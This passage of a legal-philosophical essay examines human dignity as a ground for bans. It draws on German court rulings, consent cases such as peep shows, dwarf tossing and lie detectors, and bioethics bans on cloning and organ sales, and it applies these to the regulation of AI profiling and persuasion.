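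A 1989 case about a diary also supports Alexy. Prosecutors used a murder suspect's private notes about his inner life as evidence. Four judges thought the notes belonged to the untouchable core, and the other four thought the notes' connection to the crime put them outside it. Because the vote was tied, the conviction stood. The judges seem to have disagreed about the notes because they disagreed about how important it was to solve a murder.

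Alexy later expressed weighing as a formula. If the principles on both sides are equally important in the abstract, it reduces to this:

weight of the objection = (seriousness of the interference × reliability of the evidence for it) ÷ (importance of the aim × reliability of the evidence for it)

Seriousness and importance can be 1, 2 or 4, and reliability can be 1, ½ or ¼. The objection wins if the result is above 1. In the hijacked aircraft case, killing the passengers is as serious as possible and nearly certain, so the numerator is 4 × 1. Saving the people in the stadium is just as important, but officials can only guess at the hijackers' plans, so the denominator might be 4 × ½. The result is 2, so the objection to killing the passengers wins.

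This agrees with the 2006 judgment, but for a different reason. If officials were certain of the hijackers' plans, the result would fall to 1, which is a tie, and Alexy leaves ties to parliament. The judges, however, held that parliament could never authorise the killing of innocent passengers in such a case.

Defenders of the absolute reading fear that if judges openly weigh dignity against other interests, the guarantee will become one consideration among many. In 2003 Matthias Herdegen revised Dürig's commentary on Article 1(1) and argued that judges may consider the circumstances and purpose of a measure when they decide whether it violates dignity. Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, a former judge of the Constitutional Court, replied with this objection in a newspaper article titled "Human Dignity *Was* Inviolable".

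In 2002 a senior police officer in Frankfurt had a kidnapping suspect threatened with severe pain to make him reveal where he was hiding an eleven-year-old boy. The police did not know that the boy was already dead. Some lawyers argued that the boy's dignity had to be weighed against the kidnapper's. The absolute reading of the dignity guarantee does not allow this, because the state may not torture anyone to protect someone else. A court convicted the officer in 2004 but imposed only a suspended fine.

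The judgments support Alexy in that judges consider the purpose of a measure when they define a violation, as they did for wiretaps and dangerous prisoners. They support his opponents in that, once judges have found that a type of treatment violates dignity, they do not let the size of the benefit change the result. In the judgment on bugging homes, for example, a suspect's talk of his fears stays in the core whether the police suspect him of one murder or ten. A remark about a particular theft falls outside the core even if the theft is minor, but the police still may not bug a home over a small theft, because that would be disproportionate.

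Judges can apply the dignity guarantee as a rule, without estimating benefits, if they have a clear description of the forbidden treatment, such as killing innocent people to save others or recording an intimate conversation. They have struggled with descriptions that depend on degree, such as how much of a person's personality the state may catalogue.

### How rarely the absolute rule decides a case

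The court has struck down few practices under the absolute rule. Of the six described here, it found that only one, shooting down passenger aircraft, itself violated dignity. It allowed the police to keep bugging homes as long as they stayed out of the core of private life. The rule did not prevent the holiday survey, the wiretaps, the census questions or the police software, though other rights limited some of them.

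The Federal Constitutional Court's *Selected decisions*, a list of English translations that does not claim to be complete, has five entries under human dignity. Two are the judgments on bugged homes and hijacked aircraft, and a third upheld life imprisonment. The fourth, from 1975, struck down a law that permitted abortion in the first twelve weeks, citing the state's duty to protect life. The fifth, from 1992, concerns the seizure of the horror film *The Evil Dead*.

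The film case is unusual because dignity was an element of the offence. The criminal code banned certain depictions of cruelty to human beings if they violated human dignity. The judges left the ban in force but overturned the seizure of the film, partly because the lower courts had applied the ban to violence against zombies. Lawmakers can evidently write dignity into a prohibition, but judges will read such a prohibition narrowly when someone faces punishment.

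A longer list of cases would still be short for a guarantee that stands first in the constitution. It would include prisoners kept in tiny shared cells with an open toilet, and a 2010 judgment requiring welfare benefits to cover a decent minimum. German courts have also invoked dignity against peep shows, laser games and lie detectors, although the people involved had agreed to take part.

Counting judgments underestimates the rule's influence, however, because officials and lawmakers usually avoid what they know the judges will reject. Germany has no statute permitting torture, for example, so the judges have none to strike down. In 2005, when parliament rewrote the law on bugging homes, it included the duties to stop listening and delete the recording.

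## Whether consent makes a degrading practice permissible

If a ban is justified by preventing harm, the consent of a peep-show performer or a laser-game player is usually enough to make the practice permissible. In Feinberg's example, a boxer accepts the risk of a broken nose, so the state has no reason to stop the fight for his sake. Officials may still check that nobody deceived or threatened him, and they may intervene to protect other people, for instance if his fights keep ending in riots.

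Supporters of dignity-based bans disagree about consent. In *Human Dignity in Bioethics and Biolaw* (2001), Beyleveld and Brownsword distinguish two opposed conceptions of dignity, as empowerment and as constraint. Under the first, people can normally waive the rights that dignity gives them. Under the second, their consent may not be enough, because dignity belongs to humanity or the community as well as to the individual. An adult who pays for a chatbot's insults therefore exercises dignity under the first conception but may violate it under the second.

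Beyleveld and Brownsword defend empowerment with the moral theory of the American philosopher Alan Gewirth. Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose has to claim a right to the freedom and well-being that action requires, and must then grant the same right to everyone else who acts. Kant is less help in choosing between the two conceptions, because he told people to respect one another's purposes, which favours empowerment, but also condemned suicide as using oneself merely as a means.

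### Peep shows

In a German peep show, a woman danced naked on a revolving stage while customers watched from single booths through windows that opened when they inserted a coin. The operator needed a licence, which officials could refuse if the show offended good morals. In 1981 the Federal Administrative Court, the highest court for disputes with public authorities, upheld a refusal, ruling that the show violated the women's dignity.

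A teaching case from the Freie Universität Berlin sets out the argument. The customers can see the woman but she cannot see them, and they buy the sight of her like goods from a vending machine. The closed booths, which let customers masturbate, make this worse. The judges did not object to ordinary striptease. They held that the women's consent made no difference, because dignity is an objective value that nobody can give up.

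The comparison with a vending machine is weaker than the judges thought, because a film actress cannot see her audience either, and a cinema may also sell its tickets from a machine. If the judges object that customers treat the woman as though she had no will, it seems inconsistent for them to disregard what she wants.

In 1990 the same court again ruled against peep shows, but it relied on the community's moral views instead of the women's dignity. The judges therefore didn't have to tell the women what their own dignity required, but the ban came close to Devlin's legal moralism and depended on public opinion, which was changing. In 2000 a Berlin administrative court considered the licence of a bar where prostitutes met their customers. According to a case summary from the Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin, the judges examined dignity as one of the community's shared values. They concluded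 that officials violate the self-determination that dignity is meant to secure when they protect a prostitute's dignity against her will. A statute that took effect in 2002 gave prostitutes an enforceable claim to their pay.

### Laser games and dwarf throwing

The company Omega ran a "laserdrome" in Bonn, where players fired laser devices shaped like sub-machine guns at sensors, some of them worn by other players. The city banned games that involved shooting at people. Nobody was hurt and everyone had chosen to play, but the German courts upheld the ban because the game could awaken or strengthen an attitude that denies other people's right to respect. On this reasoning, the players' consent is irrelevant, since they cannot consent on behalf of everyone they meet afterwards.

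Omega used British equipment, so the ban also restricted trade within the EU. The European Court of Justice held that protecting dignity justified the restriction (*Community law does not preclude the prohibition imposed in Germany*, 2004). The Advocate General, who advises the court independently, had argued that member states need not share a common view of dignity and that Bonn had banned only one variant of the game. The ruling therefore allows Germany to enforce its own view of dignity without requiring other countries to ban laser games. A harm theorist would still want evidence that players treat people worse after a game.

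In July 1991 Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism, began earning money by letting discotheque customers throw him. He wore protective gear and landed a short distance away on an air bed. That October the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge banned one of the events, and Wackenheim went to court. *“Dwarf Tossing”, Human Dignity and Individual Agency* treats the case as a clash between dignity and agency, because the man whose dignity the mayor wanted to protect was the one who challenged the ban.

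The UN Human Rights Committee's *Manuel Wackenheim v. France* (2002) recounts that Wackenheim at first won his challenge to the ban. Judges in Versailles held that even an affront to dignity could not justify a ban without particular local circumstances. Judges in Marseille, considering a similar ban in Aix-en-Provence, found no affront to dignity. In 1995 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, reversed both decisions, holding that respect for dignity is part of public order. The company stopped holding the events and Wackenheim lost his work. He told the Committee that dignity consists in having a job and that there were no jobs for dwarfs in France.

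The Committee, which monitors a treaty on civil and political rights, decided only whether the ban was discriminatory. It refused to consider the complainant's right to private life because he had not raised it in the French courts. It found that the ban applied only to people with dwarfism because nobody else could be thrown, and that the ban was necessary to protect public order, including human dignity. It did not explain why the ban was necessary even though he consented to being thrown.

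France's lawyers had offered one explanation, arguing that it would be shocking to abandon respect for the person to suit one man's finances, "to the detriment of the overall community" to which he belonged. If customers who throw one man become more likely to grab or mock others with dwarfism, his consent does not cover those people. This argument would also support a ban based on harm, but the Committee cited no evidence of such an effect.

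### The lie detector in 1954 and 1981

A polygraph records blood pressure, pulse, breathing and the electrical conductivity of the skin while an examiner asks questions. The polygraph rulings are more relevant to AI than the other consent cases because the examiner uses a machine to infer what someone is thinking from reactions that person doesn't intend and has little direct control over.

In 1954 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, excluded polygraph tests from criminal proceedings. According to BGH (1998), the exclusion applied even if the accused agreed and however well the machine worked. The judges objected that while the accused answers each question deliberately, "the unconscious" answers too, and the accused cannot prevent it (quoted in Putzke, *Untersuchung mittels eines Polygraphen (Lügendetektor) als ungeeignetes Beweismittel*, 2011). A trial judge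 could take note of a defendant who blushed or stammered, since people notice such things in ordinary conversation, but nobody could use a device to expose reactions that would otherwise stay hidden. Austria's Supreme Court adopted the same rule in OGH (1977).

In 1981 a man sentenced to life imprisonment for murder complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court that the trial court in Mannheim had refused him a polygraph test, which he had requested to help clear himself. A panel of judges rejected his complaint, writing that the test would make him "a mere appendage of an apparatus" (translated by Floren, 2025, in *The Legal Status of the Polygraph in Germany*). They relied on the right of personality, which the state may restrict, so they also had to consider whether the test was proportionate and whether his consent counted. They thought that even a test with 90% accuracy would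 provide only circumstantial evidence, which was too little to justify such an intrusion. They also held that his consent was not voluntary, because a man facing a long sentence cannot turn down a chance to avoid it.

Legal scholars attacked this decision. Jürgen Schwabe called it absurd to keep a possibly innocent man in prison for life to spare him a test he wanted. Gerhold, in *Der Einsatz von Lügendetektorsoftware im Strafprozess* (2020), adds that consent under pressure is often valid. A cancer patient who would soon die without an operation can still consent to it. German law also lets offenders agree to addiction treatment to stay out of prison. Gerhold explains that criminal lawyers normally treat pressure as invalidating consent only if the pressure is unlawful and the person who receives the consent is responsible for it.

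The critics were right about this defendant, because the judges took away one of his few options in order to protect him. The prosecutors' reason for charging him with murder was not to get him to take the test. Consent deserves more suspicion when the party that wants it also decides the consequences of refusing.

### The 1998 reversal

The Federal Court of Justice reconsidered the polygraph in 1998, in another case from the same Mannheim court, which had convicted a man of sexually abusing a child. He too had asked for a test, and the trial judges had refused, saying it would make him a mere object of the proceedings. After hearing four experts, the federal judges abandoned their court's 1954 position for anyone who takes the test voluntarily.

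The judges' reasoning comes close to dignity as empowerment. They wrote that the constitution guarantees dignity to protect people, and that this includes the freedom to decide for oneself and take responsibility for one's fate. To "protect" an accused man from evidence that he hopes will clear him goes against his will and his interests. He also remains a participant, because the examiner cannot get usable results unless he cooperates. The judges added that courts must not hold a refusal against anyone, just as they may not hold a defendant's silence against him.

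But they gave another reason, unrelated to consent, which they called decisive. The experts had told them that no pattern of bodily reactions corresponds to a particular thought or emotion, or to lying. The polygraph therefore offers no "insight into the soul", so the main premise of the 1954 ruling was false.

It is unclear what the judges would have decided about a machine that could read minds. If their decision depended on the existing machine's inability to do so, consent might not be enough to justify using one that could. But the judges also pointed out that courts already use psychological tests designed to draw information from the unconscious, and that nobody rejects these on grounds of dignity. Their argument about self-determination would also apply however well the machine worked.

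German judges did not let consent justify methods that weaken the will. German law forbids interrogators to use hypnosis even on someone who agrees, and the judges distinguished hypnosis from the polygraph because hypnosis switches off a person's will. Under this approach, a suspect may agree to have his bodily responses measured, but not to a method that leaves him unable to decide what to say.

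The convicted man lost his appeal anyway, because the judges found the test completely unsuitable as evidence. In the most common version, the examiner asks about ten questions. Three concern the crime, such as "Did you steal the watch?", and three or four concern older misdeeds, such as whether the person ever took something valuable at school. In theory, a guilty person reacts more strongly to the questions about the crime, and an innocent person to the questions about the past. The examiner scores each comparison between the two kinds of question from −3 to +3. A total of −6 or less indicates guilt, and +6 or more innocence. The judges objected that an innocent man may be just as frightened by the questions about the crime, since he could lose his job or custody of his children.

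Supporters of the test reported that it was right in 70% to 90% of cases. The judges did not trust these figures. Most came from experiments with staged offences, which may not put people under the same emotional pressure as a real accusation. The few studies of real cases mostly relied on a confession to check whether the test had been right. In one Canadian study, police had tested suspects in 402 cases, but the researchers could check only 89 of the results. For all 52 "guilty" results they checked, they relied on a confession. A suspect may confess, perhaps falsely, because he hears that he has failed the test, so the confession does not independently confirm the result.

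The change of reasoning made the exclusion easier to overturn, because good enough studies could undo the 1998 rule, whereas no improvement in the machine could have undone the 1954 one. In 2010 the court confirmed its position in a single paragraph and dismissed a newer study because it had only 65 participants. Putzke objects that the judges, who had consulted experts in 1998, lacked the expertise to assess recent research without them. A local court in Bautzen has nevertheless admitted polygraph tests since 2013. Floren reports that it requires the accused to take part voluntarily and allows the result to be used only in their favour.

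### Lie detectors that need only a camera

Developers now offer lie detection software that analyses people's faces, voices and choice of words. An EU-funded project called iBorderCtrl tested such a system on travellers in Greece, Latvia and Hungary from November 2018 to August 2019. After brief training in the laboratory, the system was right 76% of the time.

Gerhold argues that such software intrudes less than a polygraph, because it does not attach anyone to a machine and only helps to interpret signs that a judge could see. This underestimates the problem, because the software is useful for finding patterns that judges miss, and using a camera does not reduce how much it reveals about a person's mind. The 1998 judges were reassured by the fact that a polygraph examiner needs the subject's cooperation, but an official with a camera could analyse someone who has neither agreed nor noticed.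 The case for permitting the newer technology therefore depends more on consent, even though officials can now use it without asking.

### The right to choose one's own death

In 2015 the German parliament made it a crime to offer assistance with suicide on a regular basis. Seriously ill people, doctors and associations that provide such help challenged the law, and in February 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court declared it void. The judges held that the right of personality, read together with the dignity guarantee, includes a right to end one's own life and to accept help that others freely offer. The right is not limited to people with a terminal illness, and the state may not judge whether a person's reasons are good.

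Here the judges used dignity to support a choice that Kant thought dignity forbade. They accepted parliament's worry that old and sick people might feel pressure to die, but held that the law left people with almost no real chance of getting help to die. Parliament may instead require advice or waiting periods to make sure that a decision is free. In July 2023 parliament rejected two bills that would have set such rules.

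The judges also explained that the decision is free only if the person can form a will without interference from an acute mental disorder, knows the relevant facts and the alternatives, and is not under undue influence or pressure. The decision must also be settled, not a passing impulse. These standards concern a far more serious choice than using a music app, and applying them in full there would be excessive. They are still useful for examining consent to AI services that profile or influence people.

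### Agreeing to be profiled

Suppose Ana installs a wellbeing app that listens to her voice for signs of depression. On the empowerment view and most harm-based views, she may agree to this even if other people find it degrading. She should know that the app records her voice, what the company infers from it, who receives the result and what they can do with it. The judges in the German census case worried that computers could combine harmless facts into a revealing profile, and someone who knows only which data she has handed over may not foresee that profile.

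She also needs to know how often the app is wrong. Suppose it correctly classifies 85% of people who are depressed and 85% of people who are not, and 500 of its 10,000 users are depressed. It will flag 425 of them, along with 1,425 people who are not depressed, so only about 23% of the people it flags have the condition. A user who reads "85% accurate" and expects a flag to be right 85% of the time has misunderstood what she is agreeing to.

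Her consent may also be less free than it looks. If her employer offers the app and notices who declines, she risks something by refusing. Courts must not hold a refusal against the accused, but no general rule like this binds private businesses. Suppose a car insurer gives a discount to drivers who let software monitor them. Careful drivers accept first, so the insurer concludes that the rest are riskier and raises their premiums until most of them accept too. The last drivers to agree have much less choice than the first, even though nobody threatened them.

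The General Data Protection Regulation requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and as easy to withdraw as to give. Explicit consent is also one of the exceptions to its restriction on fully automated decisions, so a company that obtains valid consent can often go ahead. But one person's consent does not cover anyone else. If Ana's app also analyses the friend she talks to on the phone, it cannot rely on Ana's consent for the friend. The EU ban on sexualised images likewise depends on the consent of the person depicted, not the user's.

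### Agreeing to be influenced

Influence is harder to consent to than measurement, because some methods stop working once people notice them. Suppose a smoker asks a chatbot to help him quit by any honest means, including messages that play on his fear of illness. He can consent without knowing which message will arrive on which day, because he knows the aim, the kind of method and how to stop it. A volunteer in a drug trial similarly agrees not to know whether she is taking a placebo. By Susser and colleagues' definition, the chatbot's influence is hardly hidden.

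A shopper who accepts terms that mention "personalised content" has not meaningfully agreed to let a company work out the hour of the evening at which she is most likely to overspend. The phrase could cover that, but it could also cover sorting shoes by size. To get her informed consent, the company would have to tell her whose interests the system serves and what weaknesses it looks for, and many shoppers would then say no.

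Consent is least reliable when the practice itself influences whether a person consents. A companion chatbot might make a lonely user so attached to it that he agrees to whatever it asks, including sharing more data or paying a higher price. This is far weaker than hypnosis, but it raises the same question of whether the person deciding still has the will he had at the start. One safeguard would be to ask him again after a break of several weeks, without the chatbot involved. This would test whether his decision is settled, which German judges made a requirement for assisted suicide.

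Mill defended people's right to take risks with their own lives, but he would not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, because he would be giving up all his later choices. A user who lets an assistant choose his meals, friends and job has not done this as long as he can switch it off. If he signed away that option, Mill's argument would apply, and the law could refuse to enforce the agreement without deciding whether living that way is degrading.

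## Dignity and safety as grounds for bans in bioethics

For decades, lawmakers have banned some medical practices on grounds of dignity, sometimes even when everyone involved agrees to them, and others because they are dangerous. AI law is too new to show whether a dignity-based ban lasts once the technology becomes safe, or whether authorities can apply it consistently, but bioethics offers evidence on both questions.

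### The Oviedo Convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its main treaty on medicine for signature in Oviedo, Spain, in April 1997. In Article 1 of the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Dignity* (1997), states promise to protect "the dignity and identity of all human beings". Much of the convention concerns consent and privacy, but several articles forbid things that people might willingly do:

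- changing the genes that a person's descendants will inherit
- choosing a child's sex through assisted reproduction, except to avoid a serious disease linked to sex
- creating human embryos for research
- using genetic tests to predict disease for purposes unrelated to health
- making a financial gain from the human body or its parts.

The rule on predictive tests most resembles a ban on an AI practice, because it limits what others may infer about a person. Employers normally may not test job applicants for a future illness, and according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the protection of Human Rights* (1997), the applicants' agreement makes no difference. Insurers may not demand such tests either.

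States may make exceptions to this rule, for example to prevent crime or protect public health. They may not make exceptions to the bans on inheritable changes, sex selection or financial gain. The drafters made only some of the bans absolute, although they thought dignity was the basis of most of the convention's values.

They also left open the hardest question, who counts as "everyone", because member states could not agree. Each country decides for itself, and the convention takes no position on research using existing embryos. Even so, the United Kingdom, which lets scientists create embryos for research, has never signed. Neither has Germany, where critics thought the convention protected people too little.

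### Two reasons to ban cloning

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult ewe's cell. Less than a year later, states began signing the Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998), which bans any attempt to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. The preamble first appeals to dignity, on the grounds that deliberately creating such people instrumentalises them. It then mentions serious medical, psychological and social difficulties.

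Better techniques might remove the medical difficulties, but the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol to the Convention* (1998) makes clear that cloning would still be unjustified, even in a case where nobody seemed to instrumentalise the clone. Suppose an infertile couple clone the husband because they want a genetically related child, and they love the boy for his own sake. It is hard to say that they treat him merely as a means, but the ban still applies because its only test is whether the two people share nuclear genes.

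The Council of Europe's other argument against human cloning is that people have an interest in their genes being random, because random genes probably leave them freer than genes somebody else has chosen. Identical twins, however, share their genes and seem no less free than other people. The Council can reply that nobody chose the twins' genes, but then it is objecting to one person's control over another, whether or not the clone's life goes worse.

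American advisers relied on safety instead. In 1997 a national commission appointed by President Clinton published a report on cloning. In the chapter *Legal and Policy Considerations*, it concluded that the risks to the child were enough to justify a ban for the time being, even if people had a fundamental right to try to procreate by cloning. Clinton then proposed a ban that would expire after five years. Notes in the files of the White House Domestic Policy Council list the expiry date as an advantage because public views might change, as they had on heart transplants and test-tube babies. The campaign group now called ETC Group objected that a five-year ban "is no ban at all" and would end just as commercial cloning became possible.

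In 2002 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recommended a legal ban on human reproductive cloning and a review of the science within five years. Lawmakers would reconsider the ban only if cloning was likely to be safe and effective and a broad national debate on the ethical, religious and social issues supported doing so. The panel took no position on whether safe cloning would be acceptable, according to the summary of its report, *Scientific and Medical Aspects of Human Reproductive Cloning*. Such a safety-based ban does not lapse automatically, but unlike the European protocol, it can be reconsidered in light of new evidence.

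The argument from safety also faces a difficulty, which philosophers call the non-identity problem. On Feinberg's test, cloning harms a child only if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been, but without cloning she would not exist. Cloning therefore does not harm her in this sense unless her life is so painful that it is not worth living. Supporters of the ban can answer that doctors should not knowingly create children who are likely to be seriously ill, whoever those children turn out to be. This rule is sensible, but it does not depend on harm to a particular person.

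Nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human, so the European ban has not been tested by safe cloning. The same two objections apply to editing the genes of embryos. In the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *The use of new genetic technologies in human beings* (2017), a committee noted that scientists did not yet consider the techniques safe enough, and added that deliberate editing of inheritable genes would cross a line "viewed as ethically inviolable". Britain relaxed its own limit in 2015, when it permitted one kind of inheritable change, in which doctors use a donor's egg to stop a mother passing on mitochondrial disease. By then, expert panels had found the technique safe enough to try, and the convention did not bind Britain.

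### The 2005 vote at the United Nations

At the United Nations, almost every government that spoke wanted to ban reproductive cloning, meaning cloning to produce a child. They disagreed about therapeutic cloning, in which scientists create a cloned embryo and destroy it to obtain stem cells for medical research. Some states wanted a treaty against both, and others wanted a treaty against reproductive cloning only. After three years of negotiations, they gave up on a treaty and voted on a nonbinding declaration.

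The United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning asks states to ban all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with the protection of human life. Governments can read this as a total ban or as permitting therapeutic cloning, depending on whether they think therapeutic cloning respects dignity. The General Assembly adopted the declaration in March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions (United Nations, 2005).

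The United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005) summarises the committee debate, in which both sides appealed to dignity. The American delegate said that all human cloning was incompatible with human dignity. Sweden's delegate supported research but said that reproductive cloning violated human dignity. Japan's delegate promised to continue therapeutic cloning under strict conditions "while fully respecting human dignity". Britain's delegate, who voted against the text, said that it would not affect British research.

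Singapore's delegate complained that supporters of a wider ban had hijacked the agreement on reproductive cloning. The United States had a similar problem at home. In 2002 the President's Council on Bioethics unanimously recommended a ban on reproductive cloning but voted only 10 to 7 for a four-year moratorium on cloning for research, as the Congressional Research Service (2002) reports. Congress never banned either. The disagreement was about whether an early embryo deserves protection. The word "dignity" did not cause it, but did not help resolve it either.

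### Payment for parts of the body

Kant held that anything with a price can be replaced by something of equal value, whereas a person has dignity and cannot be replaced. Many people think this is why a woman may give her sister a kidney but should not sell one to a stranger. Article 21 of the Oviedo Convention follows this reasoning and forbids financial gain from the body and its parts "as such".

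The Council of Europe's explanation of the principle includes several exceptions. Nobody may sell organs, tissue or blood, but hospitals and companies may charge for testing, processing, storing and transporting them. A manufacturer may sell a medical device that contains human tissue, but not the tissue by itself. Donors may receive compensation for expenses and lost income, but no reward. People may also sell their hair and nails, which the Council of Europe regards as discarded tissue whose sale does not offend dignity.

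Some of these lines are hard to defend. The body replaces both blood and hair, but a person may sell only the hair. Everyone who handles donated tissue may earn money from it except the donor. Supporters can answer that technicians are paid for their work, while a donor would be paid for part of her body. That distinction is clear enough for officials to apply, even if donors find it unfair.

A harm-based ban on organ sales would focus on surgical risks and on poor people who sell because they are desperate. If surgeons could remove a kidney without risk and regulators could guarantee a fair price, much of the case for it would disappear. A dignity-based ban would remain in place, and some patients would still die waiting for a kidney that a paid donor might have supplied.

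### Patents on embryonic stem cells

In 1997 Oliver Brüstle, a neuroscientist in Bonn, applied for a German patent on nerve cell precursors that he hoped would treat diseases such as Parkinson's. He made them from embryonic stem cells, which scientists usually obtained by destroying embryos a few days old. Greenpeace challenged the patent. A 1998 EU directive bars patents on industrial or commercial uses of human embryos but does not define an embryo.

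In *Brüstle v Greenpeace* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union defined "embryo" broadly because it reasoned that lawmakers had meant to exclude any patent that could affect respect for human dignity. The term covered every fertilised egg, as well as any unfertilised egg that scientists had stimulated to divide, because the judges understood that such an egg could begin developing into a human being in the same way. An inventor could not patent a method that required destroying an embryo first, even if the destruction happened much earlier.

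The judges ruled only on patents and did not ban the research. Scientists could continue it wherever national law allowed, and the EU went on funding some of it. Many people found it odd that a government could pay for work that was too offensive to dignity to patent. The result is defensible because a patent rewards commercial use, and the state does not have to reward everything it tolerates.

The American company International Stem Cell Corporation then applied for British patents on cells from unfertilised eggs, which lack a father's genes and stop developing within days. In 2014 the same court ruled that such an egg is not an embryo if, according to current science, it does not by itself have the "inherent capacity of developing into a human being". The judges kept their principle but corrected their earlier understanding of the facts. What a dignity-based rule covers can therefore change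 with scientific knowledge, even if views about dignity do not. The rule could cover such eggs again if scientists altered them so that they could develop fully.

### Embryo testing in Germany

In preimplantation testing, doctors remove a few cells from an embryo in the laboratory and examine its genes before deciding whether to transfer it to the womb. Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 does not mention the method, but most lawyers assumed the Act banned it, because the Act makes it a crime to use an embryo for any purpose other than its preservation.

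A doctor in Berlin tested embryos for three couples who risked passing on serious genetic defects, then reported himself to the prosecutors. In July 2010 the Federal Court of Justice upheld his acquittal. The judges noted that the Embryo Protection Act allows doctors to select sperm to avoid certain serious sex-linked diseases. They added that a woman who could not have the embryo tested might have an abortion later in pregnancy, which would be worse for everyone.

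Parliament responded in 2011 by banning tests on embryos unless there is a high risk of a serious hereditary disease, or of a defect that will probably lead to miscarriage or stillbirth. The woman must also consent and receive counselling, an ethics committee must approve the test, and only licensed centres may do it.

Germany's presumed ban on genetic testing of embryos gave way because it fitted poorly with what German law already allowed and because a majority in parliament gave more weight to the suffering of couples who wanted the test. Nobody had refuted the opponents' argument that discarding an embryo because of its genes violates its dignity, and the Federal Constitutional Court had left open whether dignity protects an embryo before it implants in the womb. Better technology did not settle the matter either, since clinics in other countries had offered the test for years. A dignity-based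 ban may withstand improvements in safety but still depend on political support.

### How test-tube babies became ordinary

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) involves fertilising an egg in a laboratory and transferring the embryo to the womb. Leon Kass, who later chaired the President's Council on Bioethics, became known in the 1970s for condemning it. Critics feared that IVF would turn children into manufactured products. The first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in England in 1978, and more than ten million have followed. The Catholic Church still considers IVF contrary to human dignity, but most people in rich countries now regard it as ordinary medicine.

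People can get used to practices that are wrong, so a dignity-based objection that fades was not necessarily just discomfort with something new. Some of the critics' worries about IVF were also reasonable. IVF left clinics with large numbers of spare embryos, and it made preimplantation testing possible.

The history of IVF counts against the claim that laboratory conception degrades the child. Many IVF children are now adults, and few seem to think their parents treated them as products. Most of their parents wanted them for the same reasons as other parents. Evidence can bear on a prediction about how people will treat one another, even if the prediction is phrased in terms of dignity. The Council of Europe refuses to consider any such evidence about cloning, which makes its ban more durable but also makes it harder to discover whether the ban was a mistake.

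### Macklin and Pinker against dignity

Ruth Macklin's 2003 editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, "Dignity is a useless concept", argues that appeals to dignity are either slogans or vague restatements of more precise ideas. In the Oviedo Convention, she writes, the word seems to mean only respect for persons, which requires doctors to obtain voluntary, informed consent and keep patients' information confidential. She concludes that ethicists could drop the word "without any loss of content", a line quoted in *The death of dignity is greatly exaggerated* (2020). She adds that the concept is hopelessly vague without criteria for recognising when dignity has been violated.

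Respect for autonomy can explain the convention's articles on consent and confidentiality, but not its bans on organ sales, sex selection and cloning, which stop competent adults from doing what they have freely chosen. Autonomy would, if anything, count against these bans. The convention therefore uses dignity to justify restrictions that autonomy does not support, and the main question is whether it should.

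The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks it should not. In 2008 he reviewed a 555-page collection of essays on dignity from the President's Council in The New Republic's *The Stupidity of Dignity*. He made three criticisms:

1. Dignity is relative. Kass thought it shameful to lick an ice cream in public, and Pinker sees nothing wrong with it.
2. People trade dignity for other goods. Patients put up with a colonoscopy because they care more about their health.
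3. Dignity can be harmful, since despots and religious authorities use it to justify repression.

Pinker accepts that voluntary indignities such as dwarf-tossing might lead to harm to others, but he wants empirical evidence before the state restricts anyone's freedom on that basis.

Pinker's first two criticisms partly confuse different meanings of "dignity". In *Dignity: not such a useless concept*, Suzy Killmister (2010) describes four meanings that the philosopher Doris Schroeder had distinguished: the equal worth of persons, high rank, seemly behaviour and admirable character. A colonoscopy may be unseemly, but a patient does not give up her equal worth by having one. So Pinker's examples do not show that people trade away the kind of dignity the Oviedo Convention relies on. The UN debate is better evidence for his charge that dignity is relative, because governments there drew opposite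 conclusions from the same idea of equal worth.

Killmister also argues that the principle of autonomy is incomplete. A patient who has agreed to an operation may still feel humiliated if staff leave her half-naked on a trolley in a corridor. Killmister explains this by defining dignity as the capacity to live by one's own principles, which the hospital stops her from exercising. Macklin could reply that the patient never agreed to be left in the corridor. This answers the example, but it stretches consent to cover every detail of how staff treat a patient. However, Killmister's definition may exclude people who cannot form principles. *Dignity as recognition respect*, which discusses three gravely ill infants, argues that dignity can extend to such people too.

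Others point out that if dignity were only autonomy, slavery would not violate the dignity of someone who had agreed to it. *Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* notes that only some libertarians would accept this conclusion. Someone who equates dignity with autonomy could still follow Mill in refusing to enforce slavery contracts, because his reason is to protect a person's future choices and does not depend on dignity. This reasoning does not extend to the sale of a single kidney, because the seller keeps nearly all her later choices.

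The theologian Paul Griffiths replied to Pinker in *The Very Autonomous Steven Pinker*, published in First Things. He concedes that people understand dignity in very different ways, but says the same is true of autonomy, because both depend on disputed views of what human beings are. He adds that dignity and autonomy support different policies on matters such as embryo research and assisted dying. If so, Pinker cannot hold both that dignity adds nothing to autonomy and that it leads to bad laws.

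Griffiths is right about this, but his reply does not provide the criteria Macklin demands. Schulman admits in the collection's opening chapter, *Bioethics and the Question of Human Dignity*, that the Council had often used the concept without examining it systematically. Using dignity to justify state punishment requires more precision than using it to ask doctors to be considerate.

### Which lessons carry over to AI

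As with cloning and the polygraph, lawmakers who ban an AI practice should state whether they object to its errors or to the practice itself. An expiry date or a scheduled review makes sense if they object only to errors. It makes little sense if they object to employers looking into their workers' minds, because more accurate software for inferring emotions would make that problem worse.

The UN negotiations suggest that lawmakers should ban the practice nearly everyone opposes before arguing about related ones. The cloning protocol also shows the value of defining the banned act in terms officials can check, since a laboratory can compare two sets of genes without deciding what dignity means. AI practices will often be harder to define this way, because there is no comparable test for when persuasion becomes manipulation.

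Bans are also easier to pass before people start using a technology. Europe banned human cloning before anyone had done it, so the ban took nothing away from patients or companies. IVF became much harder to oppose once families had children they loved. An AI product can reach millions of users within months, and a legislature that then calls it degrading will have to persuade people who like it.

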